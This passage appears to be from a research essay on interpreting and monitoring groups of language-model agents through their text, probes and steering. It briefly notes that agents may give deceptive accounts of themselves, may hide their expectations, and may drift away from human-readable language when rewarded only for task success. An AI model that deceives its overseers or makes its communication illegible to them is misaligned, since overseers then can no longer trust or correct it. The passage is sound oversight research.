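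Najarro and colleagues argue that groups of language models are unusually easy to study because the agents communicate in ordinary language. Researchers can read the exchanges, inspect shared files and ask an agent why it did something. A simple first test for pluralistic ignorance would be to ask each agent privately what share of the others oppose the policy. The results from debates also support reading the text first, since Okawa's forecasts used only the text.

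Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's account of itself can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking it against other evidence, including activations. As with beliefs that agents write down, partner readings would be most useful when an agent has a reason to hide what it expects of the other agents.

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci and colleagues warn that a monitor can correctly label what a group is doing and still explain it poorly. They attribute this to *double opacity*, meaning that many small interactions combine in ways that are hard to follow, and some of the internal states involved may not correspond to any human concept. They give only hypothetical examples of such states. But a familiar concept would cause the same problem if nobody had trained a probe for it.

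Steering can partly check whether a label explains a group's behaviour. If a group conforms just as much after steering lowers the "expects agreement" reading in every member, the label may be accurate, but it doesn't explain the conformity.

Training agents together could make the text less reliable. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it once researchers rewarded them only for success at a task, though the messages still worked for the agents. Partner readings might show what a message led its reader to expect when the words no longer showed this, but only if the probes still worked on agents whose training had changed how they communicate.
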